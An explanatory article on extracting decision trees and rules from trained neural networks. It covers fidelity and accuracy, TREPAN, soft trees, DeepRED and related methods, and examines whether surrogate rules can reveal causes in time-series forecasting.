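# Decision trees as explanations of deep networks, and why their rules miss causes in time series

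## Explaining a network with rules

A surrogate decision tree is a small, readable model that approximates a larger model people can't read. Researchers run a trained neural network on many inputs and fit a decision tree to its outputs. The tree's if-then rules then serve as an explanation of the network. The method goes back at least to the 1990s. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1995) defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies inputs the way the network does. That definition still holds.

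Much of the data that people give to networks consists of time series, such as records of rainfall, traffic counts or sea temperatures. Besides a forecast, a hydrologist often wants to know which quantity affects which, and after what delay. Finding this out from recorded data is called temporal causal discovery. One approach is to train a network to forecast the series and then work out which series its forecasts depend on. *CausalFormer* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2024) claims that rule-based methods have difficulty producing causal rules for time series, even though rules seem a natural tool for that second step. The paper makes this claim in a single sentence, which is less clear than it first appears.

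### From a tree to its rules

A decision tree is a model that applies a series of tests to an input, then predicts an output. The tree below uses today's rain and river level to predict whether a river will flood tomorrow.

```
rain above 30 mm?
├── no:  predict no flood
└── yes: level above 2.0 m?
         ├── no:  predict no flood
         └── yes: predict flood
```

It has five nodes: two tests and three end points, or leaves. Each path from the top test to a leaf is a decision rule, a statement of the form "if these tests on the inputs hold, then predict this output":

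- If rain is 30 mm or less, predict no flood.
- If rain is above 30 mm and the level is 2.0 m or less, predict no flood.
- If rain is above 30 mm and the level is above 2.0 m, predict flood.

Every possible input satisfies exactly one of the three rules, so the list and the tree are the same model written in two ways. A single test may also combine inputs. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) uses a tree that predicts the state of a cup of water by testing the sum of the room temperature and the warmth that a heater adds. At −10 °C with 20 degrees from the heater, the tree predicts "liquid" because the sum lies between 0 and 100. The same rule works when the heater setting is unknown. In a room at −10 °C, it predicts "liquid" for any contribution between 10 and 110 degrees.

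Researchers disagree about how large a tree can grow before it stops being interpretable. Molnar, in *Methods Overview*, would call only the simplest models, such as very short trees, "entirely interpretable", if any. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, count even a deep tree as interpretable, just as they count the source code of Linux, though it might overwhelm the person reading it. The stricter view seems better for a surrogate, since a tree that nobody can understand explains little.

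A deep network has no such paths to read. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs $x_i$ by numbers called weights, $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and passes the total through a fixed curve $\sigma$, so its output is $y = \sigma(\sum_i w_i x_i + b)$. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and training adjusts the weights until the final outputs come close to known examples. AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, has about 62 million adjustable numbers, too many to read one by one. The numbers are also hard to interpret individually. A hydrologist can understand the "30 mm" in the tree by itself, but the effect of one weight deep in a network depends on what the earlier layers pass to it and what the later layers do with the result. Whole units, also called neurons, are not much easier to label. According to the review *Understanding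 AI from the Inside* (2026), studies have repeatedly found single neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts.

### Surrogate trees, fidelity and accuracy

A surrogate tree is fitted to a network's predictions instead of real outcomes. To explain a network that forecasts floods, for example, an engineer gives the fitting algorithm the inputs and the network's forecasts. The same algorithm can build a tree that forecasts floods itself if the engineer gives it past inputs and records of what the river did. Because the surrogate is fitted without those records, its rules describe the network, and they are informative about the river only as far as the network is.

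Two measures keep these aims apart. Take a stated set of $n$ inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and write $t$ for the tree and $f$ for the network. Then

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t(x_i)=f(x_i)], \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[t(x_i)=y_i],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the tree and the network give the same output. Accuracy is the share on which the tree's output matches the true label, and the network has an accuracy of its own, with $f$ in place of $t$. Both figures belong to the set of inputs behind them and can change with it.

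Suppose engineers trained a network on autumn floods, which follow heavy rain, and now run it on ten spring days, when meltwater fills the river. Tree A, the five-node tree above, is a surrogate for the network. Tree B is built from real spring records and has a single test, which predicts a flood if the river level is above 2.0 m.

| Day | Rain (mm) | Level (m) | True outcome | Network | Tree A | Tree B |
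|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 2.6 | flood | flood | flood | flood |
| 2 | 35 | 2.3 | flood | flood | flood | flood |
| 3 | 5 | 2.8 | flood | none | none | flood |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 | flood | none | none | flood |
| 5 | 12 | 2.7 | flood | none | none | flood |
| 6 | 8 | 2.4 | flood | none | none | flood |
| 7 | 3 | 2.9 | flood | none | none | flood |
| 8 | 10 | 1.2 | none | none | none | none |
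| 9 | 38 | 1.4 | none | flood | none | none |
| 10 | 24 | 2.1 | none | none | none | flood |

Tree A's predictions match the network's on nine days out of ten and what the river did on five, so its fidelity is 90% and its accuracy is 50%. Tree B's predictions match the river on nine days and the network on three, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 30%. Tree B is more useful to someone who lives by the river, but tree A is better for deciding whether to trust the network, because its first rule, which gives no flood warning without heavy rain, shows the network's fault.

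Accuracy and fidelity conflict wherever the network is wrong. On days 3 to 7, a tree can agree with the network or with the river, but not both. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, takes this dilemma from a 2004 critique by Zhou and concludes that researchers must choose. The goal is accuracy if they want a readable model to replace the network, and fidelity if they intend to keep the network and understand it. In the second case, Bewley considers it bad for a surrogate to outperform its network, since it may hide the network's limitations. On day 9, for example, tree A correctly predicts that the low river will not flood, so anyone who reads only the tree will miss the network's false alarm.

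A surrogate that closely matches a network may predict the data better or worse than a similar model fitted directly to the data. On a heart-disease data set of 303 examples, Craven and Shavlik's network reached 84.5% accuracy and their surrogate tree 81.8%, with a fidelity of 94.1%. A tree that the standard algorithm C4.5 fitted directly to the data reached 71.0%. The surrogate's richer tests may explain part of that gap, but a second direct method with tests of the same kind still reached only 74.6%. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found the opposite with a linear surrogate for a network that predicted medical insurance costs. The measure was R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate scored 0.92 on the network's outputs but only 0.67 on the real costs. The network itself scored 0.87 on the real costs, and a linear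 formula fitted directly to them scored 0.78.

Explanations also differ in whether they cover the whole network (global) or one prediction (local). Tree A in full is an attempt at a global explanation. A tree's local explanation is the rule along the path that the input follows, but it applies to the network only if the tree and the network agree on that input. On day 9, tree A predicts no flood and the network predicts one, so the path through the tree doesn't explain the network's prediction. Researchers can reduce this risk with a local surrogate, a model fitted only to the network's outputs on inputs close to the one in question. Zhang and colleagues thought a single tree was unlikely to follow a modern deep network faithfully, and observed that newer work on rules had moved towards explaining single predictions or small regions.

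### Series, windows and lags

The flood tree uses only today's two numbers. A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at successive times, and a model that forecasts it usually needs some of the past values. The two short series below show rain and river level hour by hour.

| Hour | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain (mm) | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
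| River level (m) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The window is the stretch of past time steps that a model receives as input. With a window of three hours, a model forecasting the level at hour 7 receives the rain (0, 8 and 0 mm) and the levels (1.6, 1.3 and 1.1 m) from hours 4, 5 and 6. A tree can test any of these six inputs as it would any other number. The lag of an input is the number of time steps between it and the output it helps to predict, so the 8 mm at hour 5 has a lag of two for the level at hour 7.

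One rule fits the table at every hour from 3 to 8: if rain two hours earlier was above 5 mm, the predicted level is above 1.4 m; otherwise it is 1.4 m or less. A model with a one-hour window could not use this rule, because its input would not include the rain from two hours earlier.

Kong and colleagues use a similar setup, with several series and a window of past steps. They also let a forecast use the other series' values from the current step, a lag of zero, because a cause and its effect can both occur between two measurements. They want to produce a graph in which an arrow from one series to another means that the first affects the second, with the delay written on the arrow. For the table above, the right graph would presumably have an arrow from rain to level with a delay of two hours.

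### The claim about causal rules

Kong and colleagues must interpret the trained network to derive such a graph from it. They review four groups of interpretation methods, following the survey by Zhang and colleagues, and reject three of the groups.

| Group | What the explanation consists of | Objection from Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | If-then rules from a simple surrogate, such as a decision tree | Difficulty in generating causal rules for time series |
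| Hidden-semantics | An account of what certain hidden units or layers respond to | Neglect of the correlations between inputs and outputs |
| Example-based | Typical or similar inputs | No quantities from which to build a causal graph |
| Attribution | A score for how much each input contributed to an output | None: they adopt this group |

They prefer attribution because testing how much each input contributes to a forecast is consistent with Granger causality. Under that definition, one series counts as a cause of another if its past values improve forecasts of the other.

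Kong and colleagues write that rule-based methods "encounter difficulties in generating causal rules for time series". They make this generalisation in their literature review to motivate their choice of method, but they neither cite a source for it nor test it. The five methods they compare with their own are all deep-learning methods for causal discovery, and none is rule-based. The survey that defines the four groups is little help either, because Zhang and colleagues say they rarely deal with recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step. The claim may still be true, but evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere.

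Kong and colleagues also leave unclear how much they mean to claim. Just before the sentence on rules, they call all three rejected groups "not applicable" to temporal causal discovery, which is much stronger than "difficulties". One surrogate tree that recovered a correct causal graph would disprove "not applicable" but would be consistent with "difficulties". The scope is uncertain too, because Zhang and colleagues' rule group includes rules built from a network's hidden units and weights, while Kong and colleagues describe only surrogates. Their one example, a 2018 paper by Mike Wu and colleagues, differs from an ordinary surrogate method because it changes the network's training so that a small tree can approximate the network.

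Some problems with rules for time series have nothing to do with causes. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025) describes rule-based methods as too computationally demanding on long sequences and hard to interpret when many time steps and channels contribute at once. A rule that is quick to compute, short and faithful to its network can still identify the wrong cause. Suppose a gauge upstream registers high water two hours before a town floods. "If the gauge read high two hours ago, predict flood" would be an excellent rule for forecasting, but intervening on the gauge, such as by holding its needle down, would not prevent the flood.

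Surrogate rules might miss causes for any of three reasons. If-then tests may be unable to express what a causal statement about time requires. Even if a tree can express the right rule, fitting may produce a different one that matches the network equally well. Or the tree may match the network perfectly, but the network or its training data may misrepresent the causes, in which case any other faithful explanation of that network would contain the same mistake. The two-hour rain rule shows that a tree can at least express a delay. This leaves open whether fitting a tree to a network's forecasts would produce that rule, and what would justify calling it causal.

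## Fitting a tree to a network's answers

The simplest way to extract rules from a network is pedagogical extraction, which uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Decompositional extraction also uses the network's hidden units and weights. Whether pedagogical extraction would recover something like the two-hour rain rule depends on which inputs the researcher chooses and how the tree-growing algorithm picks its tests.

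State and colleagues use only a few lines of Python to train a network, collect its predictions for the training inputs and fit a tree of depth three to those predictions. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) call this method "oracle coaching" in *Interpreting Random Forests*, where the oracle is the larger model.

### How the algorithm chooses a test

A tree-growing algorithm starts with all the inputs in one group and looks for the test that best separates inputs with different labels. CART, a standard algorithm from 1984, measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity,

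$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of the group with label $k$. The impurity is 0 when all the labels are the same and 0.5 when two labels are equally common. If a test divides $n$ inputs into a left group of $n_L$ and a right group of $n_R$, its gain is the drop in average impurity:

$$\text{gain} = G_{\text{parent}} - \frac{n_L}{n}\,G_L - \frac{n_R}{n}\,G_R.$$

In the flood example, the network predicts a flood on days 1, 2 and 9 of the ten spring days and no flood on the other seven, so the impurity at the start is $1 - 0.3^2 - 0.7^2 = 0.42$. The test "rain above 30 mm?" separates those three days from the other seven, so both groups have an impurity of 0 and the gain is the full 0.42. The test "level above 2.2 m?" produces a group of seven days with two predicted floods (impurity 0.408) and a group of three days with one (0.444). Its gain is only $0.42 - 0.7 \times 0.408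 - 0.3 \times 0.444 \approx 0.001$, so CART chooses the rain test.

With the true outcomes as labels, the two gains swap. The level test has a gain of 0.42 and the rain test 0.001, so CART would split on the level.

After each split, CART repeats the search inside each new group. It stops when a group is pure, when a split would leave too few inputs on one side, or when the tree reaches a size limit. In the flood example it stops after the rain test.

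This search is greedy: CART takes the best test at each step without checking what it will allow later, so it can miss a pair of tests that are useful only in combination. Other algorithms search for the best whole tree, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) points out that they would also work for surrogates, with the network's outputs in place of the true labels. CART is also known to favour variables with many possible thresholds, because they have more chances to produce a large gain by luck. For example, it tends to favour rainfall in millimetres over a yes-or-no variable such as whether a sluice gate is open. Mairhöfer and colleagues include an alternative called CTree, which reduces this bias by using a statistical test to choose the variable before it looks for a threshold.

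If a surrogate tree can grow large enough, it can nearly always match its network on the inputs used to fit the tree. The network always gives the same output for the same input, so adding tests to the tree can eventually separate any two inputs with different labels. In *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization*, Di Castro and Bertini (2019) measured tree size and fidelity for a network that assessed credit risk. A tree of depth 6 had 101 nodes and a fidelity of 94.2%. At depth 10 it had 291 nodes and 99.3%, and at depth 14 it had 325 nodes and 100%. They do not mention a separate test set, so the 100% may apply only to the inputs used to fit the tree.

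### TREPAN

Every split leaves fewer inputs for the next one. Five successive even splits divide the 303 records in the heart-disease data set into groups of about nine, too few to choose another test reliably. Solving this for a tree fitted to true outcomes requires collecting more records, but a surrogate is fitted to the network's answers, so we can make up new inputs and use the network to label them.

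Craven and Shavlik built their algorithm, TREPAN, around this advantage. It works as follows:

1. Label the training examples with the network and put them all in a single leaf.
2. Take the leaf where a split could raise the tree's fidelity most.
3. Generate artificial inputs that would reach this leaf, and label them with the network, until there are at least 1,000 real and artificial inputs to judge a split by.
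4. Find the best test and split the leaf.
5. Query the network again at each new leaf to decide whether that leaf needs splitting. If it does, add it to the queue.
6. Return to step 2 until the queue is empty or the tree has 15 tests.

In step 2, TREPAN scores each leaf by

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf and fidelity is estimated on those inputs alone. A leaf that receives half of all inputs and has 90% fidelity scores 0.05. One that receives a tenth of them and has 60% fidelity scores 0.04, so TREPAN splits the larger leaf first even though the tree is more often wrong at the smaller one. This best-first order matters because of the size limit: the 15 tests go where they correct the most disagreements.

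The artificial inputs in step 3 must satisfy every test on the path to the leaf. If those tests require more than 30 mm of rain and a level of 2.0 m or less, TREPAN would draw only values within those limits. It draws each feature separately, using the training data's frequencies for categorical features and a smoothed version of the observed distribution for numerical ones. It may therefore combine individually realistic values into an unrealistic input.

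The tests in step 4 can be more complex than a single threshold. An m-of-n test lists $n$ conditions and passes if at least $m$ of them hold. For example, a test might require at least two of "rain above 30 mm", "level above 2.0 m" and "ground saturated". An ordinary tree needs five tests to express this. TREPAN starts from the best single test and adds conditions one at a time, either keeping $m$ fixed or raising it by one. It compares candidates by gain ratio, which uses entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, instead of Gini impurity and divides the gain by the entropy of the group sizes.

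In step 5, TREPAN estimates the share of inputs at the leaf that have the most common label. It leaves the leaf unsplit once there is less than a 5% chance that this share is below 95%. If every query returned the same label, about 60 queries would be enough, since $0.95^{59}$ is just under 0.05.

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on heart-disease records, votes in the US Congress, and two DNA problems, recognising promoters (sequences that start the reading of a gene) and recognising regions that code for proteins. The networks had one hidden layer of at most 40 units. The C4.5 trees are again fitted directly to the true labels. All percentages come from examples not used in fitting.

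| Data set | Examples | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Voting | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

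TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's promoter tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network. Counting tests understates the size of TREPAN's trees, because an m-of-n test counts once however many conditions it lists. When every condition is counted separately, TREPAN's promoter tree had 23.8 conditions against 11.2 for C4.5's, and the voting trees were about equal. TREPAN's tree was much smaller by that measure only on protein coding, with 36 conditions against 155.

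These networks were small, so the results do not show whether the method works on deep ones. TREPAN can be applied to any kind of model because it needs only the model's outputs. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) later applied it to groups of networks, a network trained on exchange rates and a network that controlled elevators.

### Simpler tests and better samples

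Later researchers changed the tests and the way of generating inputs. Boz thought that m-of-n trees suited only m-of-n problems and could become very complex on ordinary data with many features. His method DecText, described in *Extracting decision trees from trained neural networks* (2002), returned to C4.5-style tests on one feature at a time. He added a way to divide continuous features into ranges and a pruning step that looks for the simplest tree among those with the highest fidelity. Krishnan and colleagues (1999), in an earlier paper with the same title, kept the standard tree algorithms but changed how the inputs were generated. They used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to search for informative inputs to the network, then built a tree from a selection of them.

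Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, also used one-feature tests but generated more realistic inputs than TREPAN. TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it cannot preserve how features vary together. Their algorithm describes the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own mean and spread for every feature, and draws artificial inputs from that mixture. If one cluster contains wet days with high rivers and another contains dry days with low rivers, most of the artificial days will combine rain and river level plausibly.

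The clusters also make it easy to generate inputs for a leaf deep in the tree. The algorithm calculates how much of each cluster satisfies the tests on the path, picks a cluster in proportion to that amount, and draws each feature from the permitted part of its range. An older method, born-again trees, generates complete inputs and discards those that do not reach the leaf. If one input in a thousand reaches the leaf, this method needs about a thousand draws for each usable input.

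Bastani and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, their tree approaches the one that greedy splitting would produce with unlimited queries. Their tree had higher fidelity than CART on all 12 tasks they compared, though often by a small margin. For a network that classified skin diseases, their tree had an F1 score of 0.997, where 1 is perfect agreement, and CART had 0.964. For a network that classified breast tumours, the scores were 0.956 and 0.949.

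They also checked whether repeated runs gave the same tree. They extracted ten trees from one model of diabetes risk and counted how often two trees had the same test at the same position. With 2,000 generated inputs per test, the figure was 52% for their method and 22% for born-again trees. With 20,000, it rose to 67% and 25%. So even with 20,000 inputs, about a third of the tests in their method's trees differed between runs on the same model.

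*Approximation Trees* (2018) warns that a surrogate's structure may reflect the inputs used to build it more than the model it is meant to explain. It proposes generating more inputs at each split until the choice of test stabilizes. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) measures the remaining uncertainty by how often each variable is chosen for the split and how much the threshold varies once a variable is chosen. For someone reading the rules as a guide to causes, the choice of variable matters more, because switching the first test from rain to river level completely changes the account of the network, while moving a threshold from 28 to 31 mm hardly changes it.

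### Soft decision trees

A network's output usually contains more information than a label. A network that classifies handwritten digits may give an image a 70% probability of being a 3 and a 28% probability of being an 8, while the label is only "3". In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) used such probabilities to train a tree. Training a simpler model on the outputs of a larger one is called distillation.

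Their tree differs from CART's at every node. Instead of comparing one feature with a threshold, node $i$ takes a weighted sum of all the features and turns it into a probability of going right:

$$p_i(x) = \sigma\big(\beta(x \cdot w_i + b_i)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are the node's weights and constant, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a larger $\beta$ makes the choice sharper. Each leaf $\ell$ holds a fixed probability $Q^\ell_k$ for every class $k$. The probability of reaching a leaf, $P^\ell(x)$, is the product of the probabilities along its path. Training reduces the mismatch between the leaves and the target probabilities $T_k$, weighted by the chance of reaching each leaf:

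$$L(x) = -\sum_{\ell} P^\ell(x) \sum_k T_k \log Q^\ell_k.$$

(The formula printed in the paper has an extra logarithm, which would apply to a negative number, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.) Frosst and Hinton fix the size of the tree in advance and adjust all its weights together, rather than greedily choosing one test after another. Many nodes initially sent almost every input down the same branch, so they added a penalty that encourages each node to use both branches.

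On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the true labels, while the network reached 99.21%. A tree trained on a blend of the true labels and the network's probabilities reached 96.76%, about halfway between the first tree and the network. The gains were similar on other data. Accuracy rose from 78.63% to 80.60% in predicting the outcome of Connect Four games, and from 78.0% to 81.0% in recognising printed letters, where the group of networks that supplied the targets reached 95.9%.

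These figures are accuracies, and Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity. They wanted a readable model to use in place of the network, which explains both their choice of measure and why they could mix true labels into the targets. How readable the tree is depends on the data. To explain one prediction, a person looks at the weights along the path from the top to the most probable leaf. For images of digits, each node's weights form a picture, and Frosst and Hinton could see that one node detects the strokes that turn a 3 into an 8. For a table of patient records, a node would be harder to read because it would be a long weighted sum of unrelated quantities.

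### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree on whether simply fitting a tree to a modern network's answers works. *Fidex and FidexGlo* (2025) states, citing earlier work, that fitting a simple model such as a decision tree to a deep network generally gives unsatisfactory accuracy and fidelity. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, got much better results. In their simulation, drones exchanged messages while searching for targets, and a neural network chose each drone's actions. They recorded 100,000 situations and the action chosen in each, then fitted a CART tree for each drone. On 20,000 further situations, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time.

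However, each tree had about 1,800 tests at depth 15. A person can follow the 15 or fewer tests behind a single action, but not the whole tree. Farooq and Iqbal mainly needed trees that verification software could process, and size matters less for that.

The tree reached 97.9% agreement with the network using 50 features that the researchers had designed, such as the distance to the nearest target. With the drones' 14 raw observations, which covered position, velocity and nearby objects, agreement was only 78.2%. One test on distance can mark out a circle around a target, while tests on separate coordinates have to approximate the circle with many rectangles. The designed features also included messages from other drones, which the networks used, so part of the improvement may have come from this extra information. A poor surrogate does not prove that a network has no simple rules, because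 the rules may be simple only in terms of quantities that the tree was not given.

A tree fitted in the usual way can also neglect rare outputs, because getting them wrong reduces its fidelity only slightly. *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) penalises these mistakes more heavily. If class $i$ has $N_i$ examples and class $j$ has $N_j$, the penalty for predicting $j$ for an example of $i$ is $(N_i + N_j)/N_i$. Suppose a network predicts 10 floods and 90 dry days. The penalty is then 10 for missing a flood and about 1.1 for a false alarm. For a leaf with two floods and eight dry days, the total penalty is 20 if the leaf is labelled "no flood" and about 9 if it is labelled "flood", so CORTEX labels it "flood". The tree's label then differs from the network's on eight of the ten days in that leaf, but the tree has a rule for floods.

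Kopanja and colleagues compared six methods on eight public data sets, with 100 runs on each. For a credit-assessment network with two hidden layers, CORTEX produced about 12 rules with a mean of 4.4 conditions each. A plain CART tree with weights for rare classes produced 38 rules with a mean of 6.9. Fidelity was 87.5% for CORTEX and 100% for CART. CART reached 100% on all eight data sets, but this means little because the researchers fitted and scored the surrogates on the same inputs.

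TREPAN did badly in this comparison, with fidelity ranging from 41% to 99%. It also came last for the number of rules, but that result looks like an error. Its reported mean is between 1,505 and 1,530 rules for every data set, always with a standard deviation of about 885, even though the data sets have between 2 and 29 classes. One likely cause is that the software did not reset its rule counter between runs.

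In the broadest recent comparison, Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 methods on random forests, which combine the predictions of many trees. Several of these methods would work unchanged on a network. Across 67 real data sets and 11 simulated problems, no method was best at everything. For numerical predictions, SLIM generally gave the closest match. It grows a tree greedily but puts a small linear formula in each leaf instead of a constant. For classification, they rated CART and CTree as useful alternatives to the strongest method, which extracts its rules from the forest's own trees. They caution that a surrogate can reproduce predictions closely while using different variables from the original model.

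### Which inputs to query

Any method that fits a tree to a network's outputs needs inputs, and the usual advice is to use the training data. This can be impossible, for example when the records are confidential. *Explaining neural networks without access to training data* (Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when researchers use artificial inputs instead. The network in the paper predicted which of 30,000 credit-card clients in Taiwan would default. The researchers generated 10,000 artificial clients, labelled them with the network and fitted a tree to those labels.

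The tree first split clients by whether one past payment was larger than 373,000. If it was, the tree always predicted no default. Many artificial clients had made such a payment, but only 6 of the real ones had. Nearly all the other real clients (29,928) ended up in a single leaf that predicted default. The tree agreed with the network on 25.3% of the real clients and 82.7% of the artificial ones, and a researcher without the real records could have measured only the second figure.

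Marton and colleagues avoid querying the network by using an I-Net, a second network that takes the first one's weights as input and outputs a tree. To train it, they generate many artificial data sets and train a small network on each. The I-Net learns to turn each network's weights into a feature and a threshold for every test and a probability for every leaf. It is trained to produce trees that match each network on the data that network learned from. Once trained, it needs only a new network's weights to produce a tree. Strictly speaking, this is not pedagogical extraction, because it uses the network's internals. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) also uses a network's internal structure, to find a tree in a provably reasonable time.

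For the credit network, the I-Net's tree first tested whether the client's previous payment was less than three months late, which is a far more sensible question. Its fidelity on real clients was 75.8%, but a tree that always answered "no default" would have done nearly as well. The bad tree predicted default for almost everyone and agreed with the network 25.3% of the time, so the network must have predicted no default for roughly 75% of clients.

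The bad tree was also an unlucky case, since fidelity averaged 69.2% over ten sets of artificial clients, with a standard deviation of 17.6 percentage points. This spread came from the choice of inputs, because the network and the fitting algorithm stayed the same. For one network trained on breast-cancer data, average fidelity was 84%, 39% or 32%, depending on which of three recipes generated the artificial patients. Across eight data sets, I-Nets averaged 86.2% with ordinary trees, compared with 73.2% for the best of these recipes. The comparison shows that I-Nets are useful when the data are missing, but gives no reason to prefer them when real inputs are available.

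Whether to use real inputs depends on what the surrogate is for. Marton and colleagues argue that a surrogate should be most faithful where real inputs are common, which makes sense for describing a network's everyday behaviour. But an engineer who wants to know how a flood network trained on autumn data will behave in spring should query it with spring conditions.

When a model's outputs affect its later inputs, the surrogate's mistakes also matter. A tree that steers a drone slightly wrong soon reaches places where the network would never have taken it, so records of the network's flights contain no examples from there. *SPOT* (2025) describes an established remedy called DAgger, which runs the learner, collects the situations it reaches, and records what the expert would do in each. VIPER, a version for decision trees, concentrates on situations where the choice of action matters most.

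Choosing inputs for fitting the tree is harder with time series. Neighbouring values in a window are usually close, so drawing each one separately, as TREPAN does, could produce a river level of 2.9 m, then 1.0 m, then 2.9 m in successive hours. A tree fitted to such histories may use up its tests on situations that never occur. Real windows avoid this but vary less. If heavy rain two hours ago nearly always comes with a rising level one hour ago, a test on either value separates the network's outputs almost equally well, and a tiny difference in gain decides which one appears in the rule.

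## Building rules from a network's hidden units

The hidden units of a trained network often compute useful combinations of the inputs. In decompositional extraction, researchers record the output of each hidden unit, called its activation, describe the activations with rules, and link these rules to describe how the network gets from the inputs to the prediction. Pedagogical extraction doesn't use the hidden units, so the tree-growing algorithm has to rediscover any combination it needs.

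*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on extracting rules from networks that pass information only from input to output. The earliest method dates from 1988. Most methods suit networks with few hidden layers, and linking the rules becomes the main difficulty as layers are added.

### DeepRED, layer by layer

CRED (Sato and Tsukimoto, 2001) extracts rules from networks with one hidden layer. *DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends it to any number of hidden layers.

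Suppose a flood network has two hidden layers of two units each, with activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ in the lower layer and $b_1$ and $b_2$ in the upper one. DeepRED works backwards from the forecast:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record every activation.
2. Fit a C4.5 tree that predicts the network's forecast from $b_1$ and $b_2$. Suppose only one path ends in "flood", and its tests are $b_1 > 0.5$ and $b_2 \le 0.3$.
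3. Turn each of these tests into a yes-or-no label. For $b_1 > 0.5$, record whether it holds on each example and fit a tree that predicts this from $a_1$ and $a_2$. Do the same for $b_2 \le 0.3$.
4. Repeat this one layer down: for each test on $a_1$ or $a_2$ in the new trees, fit a tree that predicts it from rain and river level.
5. Substitute the rules into one another until they contain only tests on rain and level.

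To see how substitution works, suppose the trees from step 3 give these rules:

- $b_1 > 0.5$ if $a_1 > 0.2$, or if $a_1 \le 0.2$ and $a_2 > 0.7$.
- $b_2 \le 0.3$ if $a_1 > 0.4$, or if $a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_2 \le 0.1$.

A flood forecast requires both conditions, and each can come about in two ways, so there are four combinations.

| Way to get $b_1 > 0.5$ | Way to get $b_2 \le 0.3$ | Combined rule for "flood" |
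|---|---|---|
| $a_1 > 0.2$ | $a_1 > 0.4$ | $a_1 > 0.4$ |
| $a_1 > 0.2$ | $a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_2 \le 0.1$ | $0.2 < a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_2 \le 0.1$ |
| $a_1 \le 0.2$ and $a_2 > 0.7$ | $a_1 > 0.4$ | impossible |
| $a_1 \le 0.2$ and $a_2 > 0.7$ | $a_1 \le 0.4$ and $a_2 \le 0.1$ | impossible |

DeepRED deletes the two impossible rules. It also removes redundant tests, such as $a_1 > 0.2$ in a rule that already requires $a_1 > 0.4$. It then uses the same method to replace the remaining tests on $a_1$ and $a_2$ with tests on rain and level.

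An optional step before extraction removes the least important inputs one at a time until the network's accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount, which was 5% or 10% in the experiments.

DeepRED did best on a problem that is hard for trees. Zilke and colleagues built a network by hand that outputs whether an odd number of its eight yes-or-no inputs are "yes". No single input gives any information about the output, so a greedy algorithm has no good first test. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, DeepRED extracted rules that matched the network perfectly. A C4.5 tree fitted to the network's outputs on the same 150 combinations did no better than chance on the other 106.

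The hidden units were decisive because the network solves the problem in stages, starting with pairs of inputs, and a tree for one pair can be built from just the four combinations of that pair. With four inputs instead of eight, four well-chosen examples out of 16 would be enough. But the perfect rule set for eight inputs has 128 rules of eight tests each, or 1,024 tests in total, and if-then rules of this kind cannot express the function more briefly.

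Hidden units did not always help. Zilke and colleagues also created two artificial problems with known answers. One depended on comparisons between continuous inputs, such as whether $x_3$ is larger than $x_4$, which a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate. On that problem, DeepRED's best rules were shorter and more faithful than those of the C4.5 tree. The other problem was easy to write as a tree, and C4.5 did clearly better on it.

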